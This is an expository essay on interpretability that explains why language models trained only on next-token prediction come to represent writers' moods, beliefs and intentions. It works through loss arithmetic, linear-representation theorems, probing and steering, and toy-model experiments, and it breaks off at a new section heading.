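# How Models Trained Only to Predict Come to Represent Emotion, Intention and Care

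## The training objective and the puzzle it raises

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train one by running it over a large body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. During this first stage, called pretraining, nobody labels which passages are sad or which characters mean harm, and the score used to adjust the weights has no term for grief, intent or anything else about minds. Yet researchers have found patterns of activity inside the finished networks that track such things. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a single unit in a model trained on Amazon reviews that tracked how favourable each review was. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a family of emotion patterns in the company's assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5.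 The puzzle is where these patterns come from and what they do.

### Scoring a prediction

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, a language model is formally just a conditional distribution, *p*(next token | all the tokens so far). Training a network to match that distribution is next-token prediction, and the quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. In general, cross-entropy compares two probability distributions. Here the correct distribution puts 1 on the token that actually came next and 0 on every other token, so all the terms but one vanish, as lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) work out:

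loss = −log *p*(the token that came next)

Suppose a document runs "Her brother died on Monday. By Tuesday night she still could not stop", and the next word is "crying". A network that uses only the last three words might give "crying" a probability of 0.15, for a loss of 1.90 (using natural logarithms). A network that also takes account of the death might give it 0.60, for a loss of 0.51. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over a vast number of tokens. Taking account of the death lowers the loss, even though the loss here is calculated only from the probability given to "crying".

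The formula also scores only the probability of the exact word. If the author had written "weeping" and the network had given that word a probability of 0.05, the loss would have been 3.00, no matter how well the network's other guesses fitted the meaning of the passage. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) criticises this using the example of "mom", "mommy" and "mother", three strings for one concept, and proposes training on concepts instead of exact strings.

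Next-token prediction is one of several self-supervised training objectives, which take their correct answers from the data itself. Two others, masked prediction and contrastive training, need no labels for feelings or motives. In masked prediction, developers hide some words, a stretch of sound or part of an image, and the network predicts the hidden part from what surrounds it. In contrastive training, the network receives pairs that belong together, such as two clips from one recording or a picture and its caption. Training makes the network's internal codes for matching items more similar and those for mismatched items less similar.

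A language model's training loss scores one token at a time, and knowing that a writer is grieving does little to help predict whether the next word is "the". *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why networks still keep information that is of little use for the next token. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each position in the text can draw on what the network computed at earlier positions. Errors on later words therefore also train what the network computes now, an effect the researchers call pre-caching. The network also applies the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at some positions also runs at positions where it doesn't. When the researchers blocked pre-caching in small models of children's stories, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, but parts of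 speech could still be read from the network's activity about as easily. The models could therefore learn simple grammar without the training signal from later words, but they needed that signal for something else in the stories. The researchers did not look for emotions, but a mood that runs through a whole page is the sort of information a model could learn this way.

### What the objective omits and what the text contains

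The training objective includes no social concepts, but any model trained on human writing still receives them through its data. The loss formula would be the same for chess moves or weather codes, and what a network learns from it depends on what the data contain.

One way human text contains social concepts is by naming them, with words and phrases like "grief", "spite" and "on purpose". In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) stress that a vocabulary holds thousands of abstractions, worked out by earlier speakers, that are far easier to learn than to reinvent. Their example is that people without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live in a numerate culture.

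Social concepts also shape text that never names them, through the choices people make. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, as Anthropic points out, and a guilty character acts differently from one who feels vindicated. In Andreas's account, a writer with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention, which produces an utterance. The training corpus records only the utterance, so the beliefs, desires and intention are latent variables, or hidden, unlabeled causes of the text.

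So it is not very surprising that the data carry information about minds. The form in which a model stores that information needs an explanation.

### General concepts and word habits

A network could lower its loss on the sentence about the brother with a narrow rule that makes "crying" more likely after "could not stop" if "died" appeared recently. It could have similar rules for "funeral" and "widow". Enough of these rules would predict a good deal of mournful prose without anything in the network representing grief itself. Some predictions need nothing more. Lupyan and colleagues give the example of "morning" after "Good", which simple transition probabilities are enough to predict.

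The training objective specifies the task but not how the network performs it. Critics sometimes infer from a model's statistical training that the whole model must work statistically too. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) calls this inference the "String Statistics Strawman" because it treats modern networks as if they were the old n-gram models, which only counted short runs of words.

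Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes the extreme form of the rival view, in which a model is a look-up table that matches stored inputs to stored outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include 13 × 12, so the test is how well a model does on cases outside its training data. Yetman cites an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a network on move lists from the board game Othello and left out a quarter of the possible games. On a test set that included the missing games, 99.98% of its moves were legal, against 99.99% for a network trained without that gap. In another experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names, then asked it about a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time. They also rotated the whole colour scheme, which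 kept the relations between the pairs but made them unlikely to match anything in the training text. The figure was then 36%, compared with 13% when they scrambled the pairs randomly.

Both experiments show that next-token training can produce general structure, but neither concerns minds. The Othello result is also limited, because Rofin and colleagues found that the network represented squares less well when they had no bearing on the next legal move.

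Evidence from grammar suggests that models learn both abstract categories and habits tied to particular words. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught invented nouns to models that accept pictures as well as text. For some nouns, only the pictures showed whether the word was singular or plural, because the text left out clues such as "these" and "are". The models' internal mechanisms treated these nouns much like the ones whose number the text revealed, which favours an abstract category of number. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) finds that the two kinds of learning coexist. Its analysis of six language models splits each word's internal code into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class and a part specific to the combination. The combined part alone identified the part of speech with a score of 0.94, so information about grammatical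 class overlaps with information about individual words. If emotion works the same way, a model's pattern for grief will partly represent the concept and partly reflect the words that usually go with it.

The same kind of training objective can produce a general concept in one model and only a shallow regularity in another. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) compared statements such as "tigers are striped", which people take as true in principle, with statements such as "cars have radios", which are true only statistically. All the models they tested tracked how common a property was, but models before GPT-4 struggled with the distinction itself, while GPT-4 succeeded.

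### Reading and altering a model's activity

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reports that the individual units that produce these numbers often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers.

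A simple recipe finds one. Collect activations on passages about grief and on comparable passages without it, average each set, and subtract:

*v* = mean(activations with grief) − mean(activations without grief)

We can measure the concept in a new passage by multiplying each activation by the matching entry in *v* and adding the results. If that sum rises and falls with the grief in the text, the model represents grief linearly. Barez and colleagues treat linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since some concepts lie along curves or spread across several dimensions.

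A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read a concept from a model's activations. High accuracy is evidence that the activations contain that information, but the probe may be picking up something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the frequency of certain words, and a powerful enough probe can learn almost any labelling. One check, proposed by Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task.

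A harder problem is that a model may carry information it never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that adds three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. One hidden unit holds *i* + *j*, a second holds *k*, and a third holds *i* + *j* + *k*. Only the third affects the output. A probe can read *i* + *j* perfectly from the first unit, but deleting that unit would not change the output.

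Steering tests for use. The researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model runs,

new activations = old activations + α*v*,

where α sets the strength, and watches whether the output changes. Taking a direction away is the complementary test, though a null result there is weak evidence, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Success has limits too. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction may fail on new kinds of text, and that pushing along it may shift several concepts at once.

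The components a probe uses to read a property from a real model may not be the ones that most affect the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, and broke its direction into smaller components. Deleting components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers flipped between 13% and 27% of its true-or-false replies. Deleting an equal number that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Across five repetitions, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to about 10.5% against 5.9%, so it is real but modest.

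Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a starker gap between probing and steering in Pythia, a set of models with public checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training). Probes read the target information almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint tested, at every model size, but steering along the same directions had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. An accurate probe is therefore not proof that steering along its direction will work. The result does not show that steering fails in general, because Xun tested only the simplest possible edit, at one place in the network, on short template tasks.

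### Four claims about a concept in a model

Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue a ransom note as readily as a eulogy. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with a particular character. Lupyan and colleagues note that post-training is relatively small and works only because of the large base model underneath. The distinction between base model and assistant matters here because an assistant has a steady role of its own, apart from the characters it writes about.

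Someone who reports that a model "has" a concept of grief, or of care, could mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. Information about the concept can be decoded. A probe picks out the grieving passages from activations.
2. The information generalises beyond particular words. The same probe works on passages that describe a loss without any of the usual vocabulary, or in another language.
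3. The model uses it. Strengthening or removing the pattern changes the text the model produces, in a way that fits the concept.
4. It governs what the model does on its own behalf. Changing the pattern alters the assistant's own decisions, such as whether it helps a user or cheats on a task.

Correlations can show that a representation is decodable and generalises, but showing that the model uses it, or that it governs behaviour, requires interventions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that weaker evidence never justifies the stronger kind of claim. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A probe that predicts refusal shows only that refusal is decodable. A successful intervention shows that this edit changes refusal under the conditions tested, but it doesn't identify *the* mechanism or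 show that the edit will hold up against new ways of tricking the model.

The same steering experiment can test whether a model uses a concept and whether that concept governs its conduct, so the two are easy to confuse. The tests differ in the behaviour the researcher measures. A base model may use a concept of cruelty to write a convincing villain. To learn whether that concept also affects an assistant's reply when a user asks for help in hurting someone, the researcher has to observe how the assistant responds.

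None of these claims settles whether a model feels anything. Anthropic says this explicitly about its own results, which include effects on the assistant's behaviour. Yetman argues more broadly that a representation need not be conscious, because the standard examples in cognitive science, such as cognitive maps and feature detectors, operate below awareness.

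## Theory: why predicting words rewards inferring the writer's state of mind

We can show with only basic probability that a predictor that works out a writer's mood gets a lower loss than one that doesn't. We need stronger assumptions to show that a trained network will store the mood in a form a probe can read, and no one has yet proved that the network's version of "mood" will match ours.

### What a hidden mood is worth

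Write *x* for the text so far, *y* for the next word and *c* for a latent variable such as the writer's mood. If the mood accounts for everything that connects the earlier words to the next one, then

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *c*) × *p*(*c* | *x*), summed over the possible moods *c*.

The posterior *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability of each mood given the text so far. Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities equal the true ones, so the best predictor outputs this average. The average is the chance that an angry writer would use the word, multiplied by the probability that the writer is angry, plus the same product for every other mood. In real text, the next word also depends directly on the words before it, so *p*(*y* | *c*) becomes *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*), but the average is calculated the same way.

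Suppose a shop's customers are angry or content with equal chance. At a certain point in an email, the next word is "refund" with probability 0.20 if the writer is angry and 0.02 if the writer is content. A predictor that ignores mood does best by always giving "refund" the halfway probability, 0.11. In bits, which use base-2 logarithms, its average loss on whether the word is "refund" is

−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.500.

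A predictor given the writer's mood has an average loss of 0.722 bits on angry emails and 0.141 bits on content ones, or about 0.432 bits overall. Mood information therefore reduces the loss by about 0.068 bits per prediction.

A language model has to infer the mood from clues. Suppose the phrase "still waiting" appears before this point in 40% of angry emails and 10% of content ones. When it appears, the probability of anger rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the best probability for "refund" rises to 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164. When it doesn't, the probability of anger falls to 0.4 and that of "refund" to 0.092. Using this one clue saves only about 0.007 bits on average, a tenth of what knowing the mood would save.

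The reduction in loss grows with the length of the text. In a long correspondence with 100 such points, where the word depends only on the mood, a predictor that assigns the word a probability of 0.11 every time loses on average about 6.8 bits more in total than one that is given the mood at the start. A predictor that starts at even odds on the mood and updates them after every word loses at most 1 bit more than the one given the mood, because the answer to a fifty-fifty question contains only 1 bit. Training for lower loss therefore favours a running estimate of the mood over a fixed guess.

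A network could still predict words through direct links, such as one from "still waiting" to "refund", but the number of links grows quickly with the vocabulary. If 1,000 clues each bear on 1,000 later words, the network needs a million direct links. If it instead estimates the writer's mood from the clues and predicts the words from that estimate, it needs about 2,000. It can also handle a clue and a word that never appeared together in training. This is a reason to expect an internal estimate of mood but doesn't prove there is one, and a real network may well keep some direct links too.

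### How a state of mind becomes text

Mood is only one part of what leads a person to write something. Andreas sets out the path from beliefs and desires to text formally, using the belief-desire-intention model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. It has three steps, where "~" means "drawn at random from":

1. A writer with beliefs *B* and desires *D* comes along: (*B*, *D*) ~ *p*(*B*, *D*).
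2. The writer forms an intention *I* that fits them: *I* ~ *p*(*I* | *B*, *D*).
3. The writer turns the intention into an utterance *U*: *U* ~ *p*(*U* | *I*).

Beliefs here are a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, and desires are a ranking of possible future states. The intention is what the writer wants to convey to bring about a desired state. For example, a customer believes that a toaster is faulty and that the shop honours its guarantees. The customer wants the money back, intends to ask for it, and writes "I'd like a refund".

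The utterances that reach the corpus have the overall distribution

*p*(*U*) = Σ *p*(*U* | *I*) × *p*(*I* | *B*, *D*) × *p*(*B*, *D*), summed over all beliefs, desires and intentions,

and Andreas treats a language model as a smoothed version of it. This is the refund calculation again, with a richer latent variable in place of mood.

Inferring the writer's beliefs helps prediction when a text takes an unusual turn. Andreas imagines a passage that sets out the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Grammar and general knowledge are enough to predict most of the opening, but to continue it plausibly, a model has to estimate what else someone who believes this would believe, even though the belief is false and rare in the training data. At the start of a document, the model has no information about the particular writer, and its estimate becomes more precise as it processes more of the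 text.

Andreas claims that existing models sometimes infer approximate, partial versions of the mental states of the writer and of characters in the text, and that these inferred states shape the output much as real ones shape a person's words. The first demonstration uses a toy encyclopedia by simulated authors with conflicting beliefs, and Andreas also gives samples from a version of GPT-3. When the prompt made a character called Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that a bowling ball and a leaf would fall at the same rate in a vacuum chamber. But when the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat expect the ball to land first. The same model also continued a sentence about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died by explaining that the mother had always made it, a contradiction that no writer with coherent beliefs would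 produce. Andreas picked these single samples to illustrate success and failure, so they don't show how often a model of that generation got a writer's beliefs right.

Andreas acknowledges in a footnote that the three steps leave out emotion, text with no communicative purpose and machine-generated text. In principle, emotion is easy to add. A frightened writer may overestimate a danger, want to escape it and write in shorter sentences, so fear would influence *B*, *D* and the wording of *U*. But if fear acts through beliefs and desires, it will be hard to separate from them using text alone, and a direction that researchers label "fear" may partly track a belief that something is dangerous.

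### From posteriors to directions

The argument so far leaves open what an estimate of mood would look like inside a network. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive an answer from the last step of a language model's computation. At that step the model has a list of activations *f*(*x*) for the text so far and a fixed list of numbers *g*(*y*) for each token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and converts the totals into probabilities with an exponential function. For any two tokens, this gives

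*f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₀)) = log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₀ | *x*).

If the model predicts perfectly, the right-hand side must equal the true difference in log probability, which depends on the posterior over latent concepts. With enough pairs of tokens, one can solve these equations for *f*(*x*). The result is

*f*(*x*) ≈ **A** [log *p*(*c* | *x*)] + *b*,

where the bracket lists the log posterior probability of every possible combination of concepts, **A** is a fixed matrix and *b* is a constant.

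On a log scale, independent clues about a writer's mood add up, each moving the estimate a fixed distance along a line. If "still waiting" is four times as common in angry emails as in others, seeing it multiplies the odds that the writer is angry by 4, which adds 1.39 to the natural logarithm of those odds. A second independent clue of the same strength adds another 1.39.

This would explain why simple methods work on complicated networks. Under the theorem, two texts that differ only in one two-valued concept have activations that differ along a direction for that concept. Subtracting the average activation for one value from the average for the other finds the direction, a linear probe can read the concept from it, and steering along it has the same effect as changing the model's posterior for the concept.

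The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- **Perfect prediction.** The model's probabilities equal the true ones. Liu and colleagues call this standard in such proofs. It requires enough data, a flexible enough network and successful training.
- **Discrete concepts.** The latent variables take separate values, and they account for the whole connection between the context and the next token.
- **Diversity.** The vocabulary contains enough different tokens for the differences *g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₀) to cover every direction in activation space. This is a mild demand, since random starting weights almost guarantee it.
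- **Near-invertibility.** The text almost settles what the concepts are. If *c*\* is the most probable combination, then 1 − *p*(*c*\* | *x*, *y*) = ε, and the approximation becomes exact as ε shrinks to zero.
- **Smoothness.** For the tokens used in the proof, swapping one for another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, either on its own or in context.

Near-invertibility fits the refund example badly. After "still waiting", the probability of anger is 0.8, which leaves an ε of roughly 0.2. The guarantee weakens as the writer's mood becomes harder to guess. Smoothness is also a strange assumption for a word like "furious", which changes the odds on the writer's mood a good deal, although the proof needs smoothness only for one suitable set of tokens.

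Liu and colleagues tested the result on simulated data with known binary causes. As the theorem predicts, a linear classifier recovered the causes more accurately when each example contained more observed variables, because these leave less doubt about the causes. For real models, they used 27 concepts that can be isolated with word pairs, such as male and female, singular and plural, or English and French. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, the direction found by subtracting one word's activations from the other's aligned with the probe for the same concept, and much less with the probes for other concepts. This pattern held when they used separate halves of the word pairs for the directions and the probes, and disappeared when they shuffled the labels. None of the 27 concepts is an emotion or an intention, so these tests support the theorem but don't show that it applies to states of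 mind.

The matrix **A** also mixes the concepts together. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, extend the theorem so that the bracket lists the log posterior of each concept separately, then try to undo the mixing without labels. They point out that this problem has many solutions, especially when there are more concepts than dimensions, so they also assume that only a few concepts are active in any one text. Knowing from the theorem that grief is somewhere in the mixture is therefore not enough to extract it. Labels make the task easier because the researcher chooses in advance which concept to look for.

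### Why one concept gets one direction

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) address the narrower question of why the step from "king" to "queen" points in the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman". In their model, each token corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context determines some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" implies that the next word refers to royalty but leaves its gender open.

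Part of the explanation comes from cross-entropy. Suppose the model has learned the correct odds of female to male, and these odds are the same for both pairs in every context that leaves gender open. Then

*f*(*x*) · (*g*(queen) − *g*(king)) = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(woman) − *g*(man))

for all those contexts. If two lists of numbers give the same result against every context, they must be the same list, apart from any part that none of those contexts can detect. The equal odds are guaranteed if gender is independent of the other concepts. Concepts about minds seldom are: an angry customer is more likely to intend to complain. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove something weaker, that the steps lie within a small set of dimensions.

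The rest comes from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps. Some contexts establish that the person is female, and after them "king" should have probability zero. The exponential function that produces the probabilities can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing "king" and "queen" apart. Jiang and colleagues show that this amounts to sorting contexts into two classes, female and male. Earlier mathematical work showed that gradient descent on such a problem converges to the dividing line with the widest margin. Every pair of tokens that differs only in gender poses the same sorting problem, so all the pairs end up with the same direction.

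The proof covers a simplified part of training in which each context determines only one concept. Simulations with the full set of contexts and three to seven concepts gave average cosines of 0.97 to 0.997 between directions for the same concept, where 1 means exactly parallel. In LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, the direction from French sentences to their Spanish translations lined up best with token directions for pairs of languages, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a single direction may not be enough to represent an abstract concept. This seems likely for emotion, which many psychologists describe with at least two dimensions, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how intense it is).

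A transformer can predict well without storing the relevant probabilities linearly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, mention one with hand-chosen weights that does so, solving a small prediction task perfectly. Transformers that learned the same task by gradient descent did store the probabilities linearly. Linear storage therefore seems to result partly from how networks learn, as well as from the goal of predicting well.

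### Keeping information the next word does not need

After "I bought the toaster from", the word "your" is about equally likely whatever the writer's mood. A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next word would discard its estimate of the mood here, and couldn't use it later to predict whether "refund" comes next.

Shai and colleagues give the general version of this argument. Two sequences of tokens can imply the same odds for the next token but different odds for a later one. A predictor that treats those sequences as identical will eventually predict worse than it could have. Mathematicians have proved that a recurrent network, which compresses everything it has read into a single state, must preserve every such difference to predict as well as possible. In a small transformer whose training data had a known hidden cause, Shai and colleagues found that distances between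 internal states closely matched distances between the correct probabilities for that cause (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-token odds much less well (R² = 0.31).

The proof for recurrent networks doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because a transformer can look back at earlier words. In principle, it could ignore the mood at "from" and compute it only when it reaches "refund". Rofin and colleagues therefore ask which part of the training signal causes a transformer to compute a feature at a position where that feature doesn't help predict the next word.

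They pick one layer and one position, *i*, and trace every route by which an error can change the weights. Three kinds of route are possible:

- **Direct learning.** The error on the token right after position *i* passes back through the activations at *i*.
- **Pre-caching.** Errors on later tokens pass back through the activations at *i*.
- **Circuit sharing.** Errors reach the shared weights without passing through the activations at *i* at all.

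The gradient is the list of weight changes that would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. To split it up, Rofin and colleagues calculate it once normally and once with the route through the chosen activations blocked. Let *G*ⱼ be the normal gradient from the prediction at position *j*, and *G*ⱼ′ the gradient with the block in place. Then

direct = *G*ᵢ − *G*ᵢ′
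pre-cached = Σ (*G*ⱼ − *G*ⱼ′), over all positions *j* other than *i*
shared = Σ *G*ⱼ′, over all positions.

When these are added, the blocked terms cancel and leave the full gradient, so no other source of learning remains.

Rofin and colleagues used two toy tasks to test what each part of the training signal does. In the Majority task, the first half of a sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever tokens were most common in the first. Keeping a running count of the most common token doesn't help a model predict the first half, because those tokens are random. The researchers trained some models with pre-caching blocked, some with separate weights for the two halves to prevent sharing between them, and some with both restrictions. Probes for the running count did worst on models with both restrictions and better when either was removed.

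In the Conditioned Majority task, the second half of the sequence contains the tokens that most often followed the token "A" in the first half. To solve it, one layer has to mark each token that comes after an "A", and a later layer has to collect the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the next token at the positions where the network makes them. Models without pre-caching failed to learn the task, even when they shared weights across positions. Circuit sharing can spread a feature from a position where it is useful to one where it isn't, but a feature that never helps with the immediate prediction has to come from pre-caching.

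Rofin and colleagues then studied a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. They retrained it from the same starting point and measured how much each kind of signal pushed its representation of each square towards the final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total push over training. The values are meaningful only relative to one another.

| Training signal | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
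|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning had no detectable effect for squares that did not affect the next move. The model still learned to represent these squares, mostly through circuit sharing and slightly through pre-caching. The lack of a direct signal may explain why other researchers found the model's representation of the board fragile at exactly these squares.

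The same reasoning may extend from squares to mood, though this is an inference, since Rofin and colleagues did not study emotion. The weights that estimate a customer's anger because it helps predict "refund" would also run at "from", and training to reduce errors on later words would reward having the estimate ready. But some of their results on language are evidence against relying on pre-caching in particular. In their models of children's stories, the only feature that clearly came to depend on it was the token's position in the story. In Gemma 2, a much larger model, they compared each feature's effect on the next token with its effect on later ones, and the features at both extremes were disproportionately about code and formal structure. Mood may need no such explanation, since it often helps predict the very next word and so can be learned directly.

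Anthropic reports that the emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are mainly "local", meaning that they track the emotion relevant to the current text instead of maintaining a character's mood throughout a conversation. The model can recover the mood from earlier positions when needed. This would be consistent with pre-caching, in which a transformer computes emotion where the text reveals it and uses the result later, but direct learning with circuit sharing could produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training a model with pre-caching blocked and probing it for mood.

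### Whose latent variables?

The theorems on concepts assume that human-like latent variables generate the text, and show that a good predictor would recover these variables if they existed. The theorems can't show that anger, as people understand it, is one of them.

If we replaced "angry or content" in the refund example with "has a broken toaster or a working one" and kept the same probabilities, every figure would stay the same. A model trained on those emails therefore could not tell a variable for anger from one for broken toasters. A larger corpus would separate the two, because people also get angry about parking tickets. But a model may never learn finer distinctions. It can learn the difference between caring about someone and politely displaying care only if the two lead people to write differently somewhere in its training data.

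Shai and colleagues formally describe the same problem, that infinitely many hidden processes can generate identical data. They expect a network to learn the states of the smallest such process, in which two states are distinct only if they lead to different futures. Those states need not match the emotions English has names for. The smallest process behind natural language would also have far more states than a network has dimensions, so the network would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict what information the network would lose.

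*I Predict Therefore I Am* offers a reason for optimism in an appendix. It argues that people write from a heavily compressed picture of the world, already divided into human concepts, and that a model trained on their writing learns that picture. This is plausible, especially for concepts that people name often, but it is an argument about where text comes from and is not part of the proof.

Two models that make identical predictions can differ internally. Stretching or skewing a model's activations leaves every probability the same if its token vectors are changed to compensate. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties survive such changes, so either all models with the same predictions have the property or none do. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" runs parallel to the step from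 "lucky" to "luckiest". Exact angles and distances don't survive, so the training objective alone can't explain a finding that a model places fear nearer to anger than to joy.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) shows that tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together, within limits that depend on the model and are looser for rare tokens. In a simulation with 16 groups of words, the rank correlation between distance in the model and difference in context was 0.79. But similar contexts are only a rough guide to similar meanings. "Love" and "hate" appear in many of the same sentences, so this result doesn't guarantee that a model will place them far apart.

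Real models also only come close to the best possible predictions, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this doesn't guarantee similar representations. However small the gap allowed between two models' predictions, some pairs of models within it have activations that no linear transformation can match. The standard measure of the gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is barely affected by how a model ranks very unlikely answers, but the arrangement of its activations can depend on that ranking. Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar effect in image classifiers that performed about equally well. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, which is encouraging for large language models, though they did not test any.

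## Controlled experiments: small models trained on text with a known hidden cause

Web text rarely records its writers' states of mind, so researchers test the theory by training small models on text whose hidden cause they know. They withhold that cause from the models and look for it in their activations.

### An encyclopedia by three kinds of author

Andreas built a toy world out of simple statements, such as "cats are mammals." A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, including the contradictions. Equal numbers of each type write an encyclopedia together, but each article has a single author, who lists statements that fit their beliefs.

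Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network) to predict them. An LSTM is an older type of recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the text, called the hidden state, which here was 512 numbers long. The training text marked where each article began and ended but not who wrote it.

The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, so a model that learned only how common each statement is would not favour A-type statements over B-type ones. Within an article, though, the earlier statements are strong evidence about the later ones. Suppose that the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, and that authors pick statements at random. A predictor that ignores the author has a loss of 1 bit per statement, or 10 bits per article, from uncertainty about which set each statement will come from. A predictor that infers the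 author from the earlier statements reduces this loss to about 4.9 bits per article on average, mostly from O-type articles, where the choice of set is random. Training therefore favours inferring the author, just as it favoured inferring the customer's mood.

The trained network wrote new articles in roughly the right proportions. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe at the fifth token of unseen articles identified the author type with 98% accuracy, which may be the highest accuracy possible. If each statement is one token, an O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five from the same set, and those five then look exactly like the start of an A-type or B-type article. On the same assumptions as before, that limits accuracy to 97.9%.

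Andreas also tested whether the network used this information by setting its starting hidden state to the average for A-type articles. The network then produced A-type statements in 89% of samples and O-type statements in the rest.

So prediction alone can be enough for a network to represent an unlabelled author and use that representation when it generates text. But the "author" in this experiment is very simple. A network could do equally well on the probe by recording whether an A-type statement has appeared yet and whether a B-type one has. Andreas calls the experiment an informal demonstration and points out that real authors write to achieve goals, not to list random facts.

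### When a shared cause is worth learning

All A-type authors hold the same beliefs, whereas real people agree about some things and not others. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can learn a general idea of truthfulness when truthful authors have little in common. The researchers generated arithmetic problems in which every operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one corpus, two simulated authors nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each author was truthful about a different set of operators.

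The researchers trained small transformers on these equations and probed them for whether the coming answer would be truthful, testing the probes on operators they had not been trained on. The probes did better, and their results varied less, when the truthful authors formed a group. In a second experiment, the model had to predict how an author would use an operator that had never appeared with that author. With a truthful group in the data, the model predicted a truthful answer from an author who had been truthful so far. Without one, it predicted a false answer even from the most truthful author, because the most similar author in the training data used that operator falsely.

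Both corpora contained plenty of true equations, so the result depended on whether authors who were truthful about one operator also tended to be truthful about others. The same may hold for care. If people who wrote kindly in one setting were no more likely than others to do so elsewhere, next-token prediction would do little to make a model learn kindness as a single concept. The experiment made the task easier, however, by starting every equation with a token that named its author, so the model never had to work out who was writing.

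In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed the names. Each training example contained two facts, either both correct or both filled in at random, with no label to show which. A model that detects an error in the first fact can therefore predict the second less confidently. When there are many possible answers, this reduces the loss by −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits per example, where ρ is the share of examples that are true. At ρ = 0.99, the reduction is only 0.08 bits.

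That was still enough for a one-layer transformer. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in its memorised answer whenever the first fact was wrong. The separation also appeared when 99.9% of examples were true, but not when all of them were. "True" here means only the usual answer in the training data, so a model trained on a common misconception would learn to treat it as true.

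### The sentiment neuron

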